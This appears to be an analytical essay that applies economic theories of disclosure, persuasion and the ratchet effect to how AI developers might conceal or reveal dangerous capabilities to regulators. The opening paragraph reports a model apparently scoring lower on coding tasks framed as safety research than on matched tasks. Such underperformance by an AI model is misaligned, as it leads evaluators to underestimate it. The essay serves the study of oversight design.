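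Even the description of a task can change a model's score. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the safety versions would have underestimated the model.

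*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's more optimistic argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. The argument is convincing for a weak model that fails easy questions even after a serious effort to elicit the capability. It also works for a model trained on filtered data, if the developer can show that retraining doesn't quickly bring the capability out. It is much less convincing for a leading model whose scores are close to the danger threshold.

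Anthropic has struggled to rule out dangerous capabilities in its own models, despite having full access to them and a commercial incentive to find them safe. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model needed a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it applied them as a precaution. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

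Grossman offers warranties as a substitute for disclosure when nobody can verify quality. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. A developer could similarly accept liability for any harm its model causes. But Grossman's result requires that breakdowns be easy to observe and that their probability depend only on the product. A cyberattack may be hard to trace to a particular model, its likelihood depends heavily on the attacker, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

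### How provable safety has to be

Dye's reasoning makes it possible to calculate when concealment works. Suppose that a developer with a safe model can prove it safe with probability q. Developers with dangerous models stay silent, and so do safe developers without proof. The overseer's estimate after silence is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − q)).

In an example with 100 developers, the 30 with dangerous models stay silent. If q = 0.8, 56 of the 70 with safe models prove it and 14 can't, which leaves 44 silent developers. The overseer estimates a 0.68 probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous, and it restricts all 44. If q = 0.4, only 28 developers can prove their models are safe, so 72 are silent. The estimate falls to 0.42, and the overseer restricts nobody.

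| Chance that a safe model can be proved safe (q) | Overseer's estimate after silence | Value of silence to a developer with a dangerous model | Safe models restricted, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 20 | 0 |

The estimate equals 0.5 when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3, which gives q = 4/7, or about 0.57. Concealment succeeds whenever q is lower than that, including when safety can't be proved at all. Nobody has measured q for a frontier model. Given how hard Anthropic found it to rule out that its models had reached its own thresholds, q is probably well below 4/7 for the most capable models. It should be higher for small models and for those not trained on the relevant data.

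Even a high q doesn't guarantee disclosure. The table assumes that safe developers publish their proof whenever they have it, but in the example they don't need to. If all 100 developers stay silent, the overseer's estimate remains at 0.3 and every model goes unrestricted. A safe developer that publishes its proof gets 20, the same as if it had stayed silent. Universal silence is therefore stable even at q = 1 because, as Shishkin and colleagues explain, the overseer has no better treatment to offer than leaving a model unrestricted. Safe developers need some other reason to publish, such as customers who ask for proof.

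The overseer could give developers a reason to disclose by restricting every developer that fails to prove its model safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* attributes a similar proposal to Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. At q = 0.4, that rule would restrict 30 dangerous models and 42 safe ones. The overseer in the example considers the two errors equally bad, so it would do better not to restrict the silent developers. If it considered a missed danger three times as bad as a needless restriction, it would restrict any model it thought more than 25% likely to be dangerous. Developers would then never gain by staying silent, but at q = 0 the overseer would restrict all 100 models.

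### The cost and timing of disclosure

Proof can also be too expensive to publish. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a cost, silence becomes ambiguous. Gilson explains in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* that a silent company may have bad news or just news that would be costly to reveal.

AI developers face losses of this kind because disclosures can help rivals and attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testers sometimes withhold all results of chemical and biological evaluations because they are so sensitive. In the example with q = 0.8, suppose that 17 of the 56 safe developers with proof decide they would lose more by publishing it than the 20 they stand to gain. The overseer then faces 31 silent safe developers and 30 dangerous ones. Its estimate that a silent developer is dangerous falls to 0.49, just low enough for concealment to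 succeed.

Gilson thinks the costs of disclosure matter less when two companies negotiate a takeover, because they can sign a confidentiality agreement. A developer reporting privately to an overseer is in a similar position. Verrecchia's argument therefore better explains why developers don't publish results than why they wouldn't share them with a government.

A developer that trains a model over many months also chooses when to disclose. Jiang describes 2014 work by Ilan Guttman, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz on companies that learn about their own performance over time. These companies have a reason to wait because investors interpret a later report more favourably than an earlier one, even though the time at which a company learns something is unrelated to its value.

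In Jiang's own model, a hedge fund manager chooses the starting date of the record to show investors. A new fund trades with its own money for a while before it approaches investors, who don't know when it began, so the manager can drop the early weeks. If the weekly results were bad, bad, good, good, good, the full record has one more good week than bad, but the last three weeks have three more. Investors' suspicion discourages some of this cutting. If the results were good, bad, good, good, the whole record and the last two weeks each have two more good weeks than bad. In Jiang's equilibrium the manager shows the whole record, because investors would be more likely to suspect that a short one had been cut to hide bad weeks.

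A developer could also publish results only from checkpoints saved after a safety intervention. An overseer would be more likely to notice this if it knew when training started and when the developer saved its checkpoints. Advance notice of training dates, which Belfield proposed for other reasons, would therefore help the overseer interpret a developer's later silence.

Developers publish a good deal without being forced to, including system cards that describe embarrassing incidents. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) offers one possible explanation. In its model, two firms competing for an investor's money decide how informative their reports will be while a regulator considers imposing a standard. The threat makes them disclose more, but mostly just enough to make regulation not worth its cost. When regulation costs little, the firms can sometimes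 prevent it only if one discloses more than the other, and each would prefer the other to do so. If AI developers are in a similar position, what they disclose now is little evidence of what they would disclose without the threat of regulation.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A developer with a legal duty to report dangerous findings can still avoid having any to report. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), an expert investigates a question in private and then advises someone with different interests. As long as the expert can prove good news, the other person ends up knowing everything the expert found, but the expert still influences the decision by choosing what not to find out.

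Suppose the developer in the numerical example hasn't yet tested its model and agrees with the overseer that the chance of danger is 0.3. The law requires it to report whatever it knows, but doesn't require it to test. If it doesn't test, it has nothing to report, the overseer's estimate stays at 0.3, and the developer gets 20. If it tests, it has a 70% chance of finding nothing and getting 20, and a 30% chance of having to report the capability and getting 0, for an average of 14. Testing therefore lowers the developer's average payoff by 6, even if the test is free. Without the duty, the developer could test, keep a bad result to itself and still get 20.

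Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found the same paradox for consumer products, where a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, and the seller has to test and publish to remove that suspicion. Under a mandate, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested, because a law-abiding seller with a result would have published it.

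Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weigh the two effects. Firms in their model can pay to learn how harmful their product is. Under a duty to disclose, consumers learn everything the firms know, but fewer firms investigate. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms investigate, and those with favourable findings publish them. Either rule can be better for society, depending on the costs and benefits. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favours mandatory disclosure by sellers more, because sellers who may keep silent spend too much on investigating. Excessive testing seems a minor worry when developers are testing whether a model can break into protected networks.

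Private suspicions make the problem worse. A developer that privately puts the chance of danger at 0.6 expects only 8 from testing and reporting, so it loses 12 by testing, even if the test is free. One that puts the chance at 0.1 expects 18 and loses only 2. The developers whose testing would most benefit society therefore have the least private incentive to test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when sellers know more than buyers before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure can then be better. AI developers are such sellers, since they know the training data and have watched the model improve.

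A duty to disclose without a duty to test would probably discourage testing for some capabilities more than others. A company that sells a coding model has to measure how well the model writes and repairs software, and will learn a lot about its hacking ability in the process. The company has little commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The duty is therefore most likely to reduce testing for dangers unrelated to a product.

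A firm that has a duty to test can't choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier rider or for how long the cables last.

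AI tests leave even more room for choice, because the result depends so much on effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test setup unless it says how the testers elicited them. AISI has warned that the most informative evaluations may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A developer could satisfy a loosely worded duty by testing on a small budget, using a version of the model that refuses most requests. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) conclude that sellers who choose their own tests will probably choose simple pass/fail ones, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

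A well-specified duty to test would set the checkpoints, the minimum computing budget and the elicitation methods, and would require testing a version without safeguards. The overseer would then know that the developer has a result, so it could no longer attribute the developer's silence to not having one. A low score would also be more convincing after a demanding test, which raises q. But a developer whose test finds the capability still gets 0 for reporting it and 20 if it can pass off a low-effort test as a thorough one.

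## Who gains when a developer commits to a disclosure policy?

A developer could commit to reporting a test result before it knows what the result will be. In the numerical example, where the overseer starts at 0.3, the developer has no reason to commit, since silence is worth 20 to it and being bound to report is worth only 14 on average. Commitment becomes attractive when the overseer is worried enough to restrict models by default.

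Suppose the overseer instead starts out thinking a model is 60% likely to be dangerous, perhaps because the developer's previous model came close to breaking into well-defended networks. It still restricts any model it thinks is more than 50% likely to be dangerous, so without more information it restricts every model and the developer gets 0. If the developer commits to full disclosure and its tests are perfect, the 40% of models that are safe go unrestricted and its average payoff rises to 8, which is half of what it could get by committing to a policy that reveals less.

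### The policy a developer would choose

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain the idea with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but by law must report all findings honestly. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and still convicts 60% of defendants.

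A developer can do the same. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are dangerous and 40 are safe. The developer commits to running a test that all 40 safe models and 40 of the 60 dangerous ones pass, and to reporting the result. When a model passes, the overseer estimates a 0.5 probability that it is dangerous, which is just low enough for the overseer to leave it alone. The other 20 models fail, and the overseer knows that all of them are dangerous. The developer's average payoff is 16.

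The overseer's estimates are correct after either result, so the developer has not fooled it. The estimates also average to the starting estimate of 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational belief puts no other limit on the choice of test. The developer therefore wants as many models as possible to receive an estimate of 0.5. If a pass lowered the estimate to 0.4, fewer models could pass, and the developer would gain nothing in return because the overseer already leaves models alone at 0.5.

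If p is the overseer's starting estimate and p is above 0.5, the developer's best average payoff is

40(1 − p).

On a graph of payoff against estimate, this is a straight line from 20 at an estimate of 0.5 down to 0 at an estimate of 1. The line is part of what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that is at least as high as the developer's payoff at every estimate. For estimates below 0.5, the curve is flat at 20, which the developer already gets by staying silent.

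A developer could let two thirds of dangerous models pass without deliberately randomizing the results, by using a small computing budget or a weak elicitation method. Such a test would look respectable, since it never raises a false alarm and the developer reports every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under the sender's best policy, more information never helps the sender, whatever the initial result. The developer is the sender here, so it would have no wish to test further.

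### What the overseer gets

The overseer gains nothing from this policy, which only exchanges 40 needless restrictions for 40 missed dangers, mistakes it considers equally bad.

| Policy | Models that pass, out of 100 | Dangerous models that pass | Overseer's mistakes | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Developer's best policy | 80 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
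| Test that catches 90% of dangerous models | 46 | 6 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Full disclosure | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the overseer considers missing a dangerous model three times as bad as restricting a safe one, and so restricts any model with more than a 25% chance of being dangerous. It still does no better by its own standards. The developer would then choose a test that about 13 dangerous models pass. Since each of those counts three times, passing them is again about as bad as restricting 40 safe models.

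A binding policy can therefore be a bad one, so the overseer has to regulate its content too. The table suggests that the overseer can do this. A developer that faces restriction by default prefers even full disclosure to no information, so it should accept a demanding test if the alternative is no test. Requiring the test to catch at least a third of dangerous models would change nothing, because the developer's preferred test already does. A stricter requirement would prevent one mistake for each additional dangerous model caught.

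Enforcing a minimum detection rate would require models known to have the capability being tested for. Developers could build some deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute and its partners did for their auditing game, but a test that detects the capability in those models might miss it in a model that acquired it in ordinary training.

### What makes the commitment credible

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several real situations in which a sender is bound to report. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling any patients, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Departing from the registered design invalidates the study.

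Registering tests in advance can be enough, even without a duty to report the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who can hide results but not falsify them, and whose choice of test is public. The possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment, because the receiver knows that a result exists and treats silence as bad news. An overseer could get the same effect if developers registered their capability tests before training and it could rerun them.

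A register would still miss what a developer learns by accident. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor in their example controls what information exists, while a real prosecutor would have to disclose the testimony if an unexpected witness came forward. Anthropic learned a great deal about Mythos Preview from incidents during internal use, which no registered test would have covered. A disclosure policy needs a separate rule for such discoveries.

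Enforcement can also be unreliable. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a policy that binds the sender only with some probability, where the receiver can't tell when it binds. Suppose a full-disclosure policy binds the developer half the time, and otherwise the developer can report a pass for any model. Thirty dangerous models then pass alongside the 40 safe ones. The overseer estimates a 0.43 probability that a passing model is dangerous, so it leaves all 70 alone and makes 30 mistakes instead of 40. If the policy binds less than a third of the time, that probability is above 0.5, and the overseer restricts everything. Imperfect enforcement can therefore help both sides, but only if the policy binds often enough.

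Zhang and Li assume the policy is already in place. They say their result doesn't show that a sender with private information would adopt it voluntarily.

### Committing after learning something

The persuasion calculation assumes that the developer doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous. Paris School of Economics' *Informed persuasion* (2021) points out that a drug company may have private data on a drug before it registers a trial. A developer may likewise have tested an early checkpoint before it proposes a disclosure policy, in which case its choice of policy reveals something about what it found. If it offers a test that most dangerous models pass, the overseer has reason to wonder why it didn't offer a better one.

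Economists call this the informed-principal problem, which Roger Myerson analysed in 1983. Eduardo Perez-Richet applied it to persuasion in 2014, for the case of two states of the world and two actions. Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, extend the analysis to any finite number of states and actions. They look for policies that senders would keep once they know the truth. A policy fails this test if switching to another would make some senders strictly better off when the receiver believes that only senders who gain would switch.

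When the overseer can only restrict a model or leave it alone, and the developer always wants it left alone, the developer loses nothing by waiting to commit until it knows whether its model is safe. It can still propose the policy that was best for it beforehand. Under that policy, a developer with a safe model is certain to pass and gets 20, the maximum. A developer with a dangerous model averages 13.3, so only it could gain from proposing something else, and the overseer would treat such a proposal as an admission that the model is dangerous. Koessler and Skreta prove this result for settings with two actions in which the sender wants the same action whatever the truth.

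Their criterion doesn't pick out a single policy, however, because full disclosure also satisfies it. Without the criterion, almost any outcome can be stable. Even an outcome in which the overseer restricts every model is stable if the overseer may respond to any unexpected proposal by assuming the worst and ignoring the test results.

Giving the overseer a third option creates a conflict between developers. Suppose a more cautious overseer can also let a model operate under monitoring, which is worth 15 to the developer over the two stages. The overseer restricts a model if its estimate is above 0.5, monitors it if the estimate is above 0.2 but no higher than 0.5, and leaves it alone otherwise. A developer that commits in ignorance chooses the same lax test as before. Eighty models pass, the overseer monitors them all, and the developer's average payoff is 12.

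A developer that already knows its model is safe gets 15 under this policy but could get 20 by proving the model safe. It will therefore propose a stricter test, leaving only developers with dangerous models to propose the lax one. Under Koessler and Skreta's criterion, the surviving policy that most favours developers is a test that only 10 of the 60 dangerous models pass. Fifty models then pass, and the overseer, who estimates a 0.2 probability that a passing model is dangerous, leaves them alone. The developer's average payoff falls from 12 to 10.

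Late commitment can thus leave the developer worse off and give the overseer better information. Koessler and Skreta find an extreme case with a lobbyist and a politician who can choose among many levels of support. For some preferences, a lobbyist who commits before learning the truth reveals almost nothing, while one who commits after learning it reveals almost everything.

The overseer benefits only if safe developers can propose a stricter test. Koessler and Skreta let the sender choose any test, including a perfect one, but proving that the most capable AI models are safe is often impossible. If no available test can bring the overseer's estimate down to 0.2, a safe developer can't do better than monitoring, so it has no reason to reject the lax policy.

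### How early a developer would have to commit

A developer with partial information may still keep to the disclosure policy it would have chosen with none. Koessler and Skreta show this with the example of a prosecutor. The chance that the defendant is guilty starts at one in six. The judge convicts if it reaches one in three and imposes a longer sentence if it reaches two in three. One type of prosecutor has learned that the defendant is innocent, and the other has inconclusive evidence of guilt. The prosecutor keeps to the policy chosen in ignorance if that evidence leaves the second type's estimate of guilt at one in three or below. With stronger evidence, the second type would prefer a policy that gives some chance of the longer sentence.

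The same calculation for the developer with the monitoring option gives a narrow margin. The lax policy survives only while a developer with encouraging early results still puts the chance of danger at 0.5 or more. That chance starts at 0.6, and a result one and a half times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one lowers it to 0.5.

None of this theory refers to training stages, but it suggests which ones to examine. A developer is never fully ignorant, because before pre-training starts it already knows its data, its computing budget and its previous model's scores, and it can use scaling laws to forecast performance. Its uncertainty probably shrinks fastest when it tests the first checkpoints. By the end of pre-training, it may be too late to commit cleanly on a capability that consists mainly of knowledge, such as answering questions about viruses. The developer could remain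 uncertain for longer about the model's ability to break into networks, which reinforcement learning may strengthen.

Committing to a policy before knowing the likely test results is harder for updates, because the developer has already tested the model it is updating. If persistence is 0.9, a developer that found the capability in the earlier model is close to certain, before training the update, that the update will have it too. The developer would have to commit to a policy for the update before testing the earlier model.

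Another solution is to take the choice away from the individual developer. If the overseer writes the policy, or if all developers adopt the same one, the overseer learns nothing about a particular model from its developer's acceptance of the policy. According to Koessler and Skreta, Myerson's work implies that this need not reduce what developers can achieve. Any outcome they could reach by choosing different policies is also possible under one common policy that incorporates those differences. Agreeing on that common policy is difficult, since developers with safe models may want a stricter one than the rest.

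### When a developer can do without commitment

In the earlier example, the overseer has only two options and a starting estimate of 0.6. If developers with safe models can prove their models are safe, they will, and the overseer will restrict the rest. The developer's average payoff is then 8, and being able to commit to its best policy would add another 8. The gain from commitment can disappear when developers have more ways to tell part of the truth.

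Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender who knows the truth and can make only true statements, however vague. This sender can do as well as it would by committing to a policy in advance if and only if some best commitment policy always treats the same kind of model the same way and leaves no sender preferring to reveal everything. When all dangerous models are alike, the developer's best policy fails the first condition because it lets two thirds of them through at random. A developer that knows its model is dangerous can't make a true statement that places the model among the two thirds that get through.

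Real models differ, so suppose that 20 of the dangerous models can break into the test network on a small computing budget and the other 40 need a budget ten times as large. The overseer considers all 60 equally dangerous. Developers with the 40 safe models and the 40 that need the larger budget can all truthfully report that their model failed on the small budget. The overseer's estimate after such a report is 0.5, so it leaves all 80 alone. The developer averages 16 without having promised anything. Titova and Zhang find that when the receiver has two actions and the possible states vary continuously, the sender does as well with verifiable reports as with commitment.

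With three options, whether a sender gains from commitment depends on how much it values the middle one. Shishkin and colleagues describe a seller who can sell nothing, a basic product, or the product with an add-on. If selling the basic product is worth half as much to the seller as selling both, the seller earns as much from truthful reports as from commitment. If it is worth 60% as much, the seller earns less from truthful reports. This is because the best commitment policy requires some sellers of high-quality products to sell only the basic version, and without commitment they would reveal their quality to sell the add-on too. A developer may similarly gain more from commitment when the overseer can offer an attractive intermediate option, such as monitored use.

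Even secret testing doesn't necessarily hurt a developer. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a sender who doesn't yet know the truth, runs tests in private, and discloses whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. Suppose that on each run of a test, a safe model always passes and a dangerous model has an even chance of passing. The developer has time for one run with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. It reports one pass if it gets any.

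Two thirds of the dangerous models will pass at least once. Taken at face value, one pass would lower the overseer's estimate from 0.6 to 0.43. Because the overseer knows that the developer may have tried several times, it lowers its estimate only to 0.5, which is still low enough for it to leave the model alone. The developer gets 16, the same as it would by committing to the best policy.

Arieli and Stewart's main result requires that the sender can always run at least one test and that the receiver can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way the sender dislikes enough. Restriction is such a response. The receiver must also know the odds of extra runs, which an overseer could estimate only roughly. The result shows only that a favourable outcome is possible. Arieli and Stewart note that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, using a stricter definition of equilibrium in a similar model, found conditions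 under which a sender can't match the payoff it would get by committing.

These results give less reason to expect developers to bind themselves voluntarily. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never do better by communicating without commitment than with it, but a developer that can get 16 from selective reports has nothing to gain from a binding policy. The overseer would gain from one, because selective reports leave it with 40 mistakes and a demanding policy could remove most of them.

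### Whether the overseer should bind itself too

An overseer could also commit in advance to how it will respond to disclosures, for example by promising leniency to developers that report dangerous capabilities. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies a setting in which someone holding verifiable evidence always wants the highest possible reward, while the person setting the reward wants it to fit the truth. Under conditions the paper calls natural, promising a reward policy in advance produces the same outcome as choosing the reward after seeing the evidence. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves a similar result for several agents, some of whom may want the opposite of what others want.

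The overseer would like to treat silent developers better if their models are safe, but these developers have no proof of safety, and a promise from the overseer doesn't give them any. It would also like to find the silent developers with dangerous models so it can restrict them. But those developers will come forward only if the overseer promises to treat them at least as well as developers that stay silent, which defeats the purpose of finding them.

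The original example, with a starting estimate of 0.3 and proof available for 40% of safe models, illustrates this. If the overseer promises leniency, the 30 developers with dangerous models may report them, but the overseer must still leave those models unrestricted, as it would without a promise. Promising to restrict every silent developer would cause more mistakes than it would prevent.

Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that all evidence is true, that agents can present everything they have, and that the principal knows what evidence each type of agent would hold. They also require every type to rank the outcomes in the same order or exactly the reverse order, and the principal's interests to have a particular mathematical relation to the agents'. When there are only two outcomes, these conditions on preferences always hold.

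Capability tests meet some of these conditions. A successful break-in that the overseer can reproduce is true evidence. The theorem can apply even though safety is hard to prove, because it covers Dye's case, in which some agents have no evidence to show. A developer can probably present all its test scores in a confidential report, though doing the same for everything in a training transcript would be much harder. But an overseer rarely knows what evidence a developer with a given model would have. The theorem also takes the evidence as given, while developers decide which tests to run, so a promise of leniency might be worth making simply because it removes a reason not to test.

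In *The (No) Value of Commitment*, Hancart (2025) shows that the result can also fail when the principal has three options. In one example, the middle option gives an agent with bad news most of what it wants. The principal does better by promising that option to anyone who reveals bad news, and giving everyone else a high chance of the best outcome and a small chance of the worst.

Monitoring could play this role for AI. Suppose that the overseer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.6, and that developers can prove danger but not safety. Monitored use is worth 18 to a developer, and unrestricted use is worth 20. Because monitoring removes most of the danger, the overseer counts a monitored dangerous model as a fifth of a mistake. It counts a monitored safe model as three tenths. Without a promise, the overseer would restrict any model that a developer admitted was dangerous,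 so no developer would admit it. The overseer's best response is then to monitor all 100 models, which counts as 24 mistakes.

Now suppose the overseer promises to monitor any model whose developer reports the capability, restrict a random 10% of the others, and leave the rest alone. A developer with a dangerous model gets 18 by reporting and an average of 18 by staying silent, so it is just willing to report. The overseer's loss falls to 16, with 12 from the monitored dangerous models and 4 from the safe ones it restricts. Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only if monitoring that preserves this much of the developer's benefit also preserves much more of the danger than it does here.

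The arrangement works only if developers believe the overseer. If they expected it to restrict 9% of silent developers instead of 10%, all those with dangerous models would stay silent, and the overseer's cost would rise to about 58. Once the reports arrived, the overseer would also be tempted to break its promise by restricting the models it now knew were dangerous and sparing the safe ones.

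## Why might a promise made at one stage fail at the next?

A developer that promises before training to report dangerous capabilities has to keep the promise after a test has found one. By then, reporting is far less appealing than it seemed when the developer made the promise, because the overseer will restrict the model and take the report into account when judging the next version. Economists call it the ratchet effect when people hide what they can do because revealing it would bring them harsher terms later.

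### The price of an early report

Suppose the developer in the numerical example finds the network-breaking capability at the start of the first stage. It values the two stages equally, and nobody audits it. If it stays silent, both stages go unrestricted and it gets 20. If it reports, the overseer restricts the first stage, which costs the developer 10. The overseer also knows what to look for in the second stage. With persistence r, it finds the capability again with probability r and restricts the model a second time, so the report costs another 10r on average. The price of honesty is therefore

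10 + 10r.

If the capability never lasts, r is 0 and the loss is 10. At r = 0.9, a reasonable value for a model fine-tuned from the same weights, the loss is 19. The loss grows with the number of training stages. If a capability that disappears never returns, the loss over five stages at r = 0.9 is about 41, out of the 50 that five unrestricted stages are worth.

Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance of finding the capability, so a promise to report it costs 5.7 on average. If the test does find it, keeping the promise costs 19. The developer can save money by waiting until the second stage to report, which costs only 10r, or 9 when r = 0.9.

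The formula assumes that the overseer can tell in the second stage whether the capability is gone. If it can't, it has to rely on persistence alone. At r = 0.9, it would then restrict every model that once had the capability, which raises the price to 20. Because absence is so hard to prove, a developer that has removed a capability may still face restrictions for having reported it.

### Why firms hide how productive they are

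In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied this problem in centrally planned economies. A planner pays a factory a bonus for its output without knowing how productive the factory is. If output is high, the planner infers that the factory is productive and sets harder terms for the next period. Managers foresee this and produce less than they could. Freixas and colleagues mention similar cases outside planned economies, such as a fast typist who is given more typing and an efficient regulated firm whose regulator cuts the price it may charge.

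The model has two kinds of factory, productive and unproductive, and two periods. The planner can't commit in advance to the terms it will set in the second period. Once it knows that a factory is productive, it leaves the factory only the minimum profit needed to keep it operating. If the planner is unsure, it has to leave a productive factory some extra profit. The productive factory therefore weighs the money it would lose now by producing as little as an unproductive one against the extra profit it would keep later. If hiding costs little, both kinds produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing. If hiding costs a lot, the productive factory reveals itself, and at costs in between it hides some of the time.

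The planner can pay for the information by raising the first-period bonus, which makes low output more costly to the factory. In one of their examples, the cost of producing y units is ky²/2θ, where θ is the factory's productivity and k is a constant. Let H and L be the productivities of the two kinds of factory, s the value of a unit of output to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising money, and δ the weight that both sides give the second period. The productive factory always reveals itself only if the first-period bonus per unit is at least

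s√(δH / (H − L)).

If both periods carry equal weight, a factory twice as productive as the other must receive a bonus worth about 1.4 times the value of its output. If it is only 25% more productive, the bonus must be 2.2 times that value. Getting a factory to reveal its productivity can therefore be so expensive that the planner prefers not to find out.

Freixas and colleagues describe another way for the planner to get the information: offer terms so poor that the unproductive factory shuts down. A productive factory can then hide its productivity only by producing nothing. Under some conditions this is the planner's best policy, even though the planner would want both factories open if there were only one period. The overseer uses a similar method when it restricts some silent developers at random to make silence less attractive to those with dangerous models.

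A developer has even more reason to hide than these factories do, because staying silent also benefits it in the first stage, while a factory gives up part of its bonus now to protect its later profits. Only the 10r part of the developer's loss from reporting comes from the ratchet effect. But if the developer has tested a checkpoint and not put it to use, it may lose almost nothing from a first-stage restriction. Nearly all of the loss from reporting that checkpoint then comes from the effect on later versions, so a promise about later treatment would have the most influence there.

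### When every degree of capability matters

The problem gets worse with more than two kinds of firm. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) analysed a regulator that pays a firm for a project in each of two periods. The firm's costs depend on its managers' effort and on its efficiency, which only the firm knows and which can take any value in a range. The regulator sees only the total cost. If firms can quit after the first period and the regulator can't bind itself to second-period terms, no first-period payment scheme gets every firm to reveal its efficiency.

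The proof considers a firm that slightly overstates its costs and one that slightly understates them. Let g be a firm's first-period gain per unit of overstatement. Overstating also earns the firm a second-period profit worth δ per unit, because the regulator thinks it needs more money than it does. The firm will be honest only if g + δ is zero or less, so overstating must cost it at least δ per unit in the first period. But then a firm that understates its costs gains at least δ per unit in the first period, and it can quit before the harder terms arrive. To prevent that, g must be zero or more. The two conditions can't both hold if the second period matters at all.

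These firms can pretend to be more efficient than they are, at least for one period, but a developer can't show an overseer a reproducible break-in that its model is unable to perform. The overseer could therefore reward early reports of danger without attracting false ones. In the two-stage example, a reward of 19 would make a developer with a dangerous model as well off as one with a safe model. A larger reward would give developers a reason to deliberately train the dangerous capability into their models.

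Laffont and Tirole also find that firms may reveal their efficiency in broad groups when they won't reveal it exactly. If a manager's disutility from effort e is αe²/2, the regulator can offer a short list of cost targets more than δ/α apart, and firms of similar efficiency will choose the same one. But when the regulator's uncertainty is small, the best simple scheme is a single target for everyone, which reveals nothing about their efficiency. An overseer may likewise get more honest answers about broad bands of capability than about exact scores, particularly if only moving between bands has consequences.

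These planners and regulators all know that firms may be hiding something, but the client in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) doesn't suspect it. The client infers from experience what a contractor can do, then designs the best contract for those abilities. Suppose a job is worth 10 to the client and costs the contractor 4. If the client can't verify costs, the contractor can make the job appear to cost 10, receive 10 for it and keep the entire surplus of 6. Even if the client can verify costs, the contractor still secures at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus by choosing which abilities to show.

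The contractor must always act as if it has only the abilities it has shown, so that the client suspects nothing. This might restrain a developer that sells its model openly, because using a hidden capability could reveal it, but it would do little to restrain one that uses the capability only inside the company.

### Promising to limit later use

The overseer could reduce what the developer loses by reporting early if it promised to limit how it later uses the report. It might promise not to restrict the second-stage model even if the capability persists, or to let the model operate under monitoring. Suppose monitored use is worth 9 per stage to the developer. The table shows how much the developer loses by reporting in the first stage, assuming the overseer still restricts the model in that stage.

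| If the capability persists, the overseer will | Price at r = 0 | Price at r = 0.5 | Price at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the second stage | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Monitor the second stage | 10 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Leave the second stage alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

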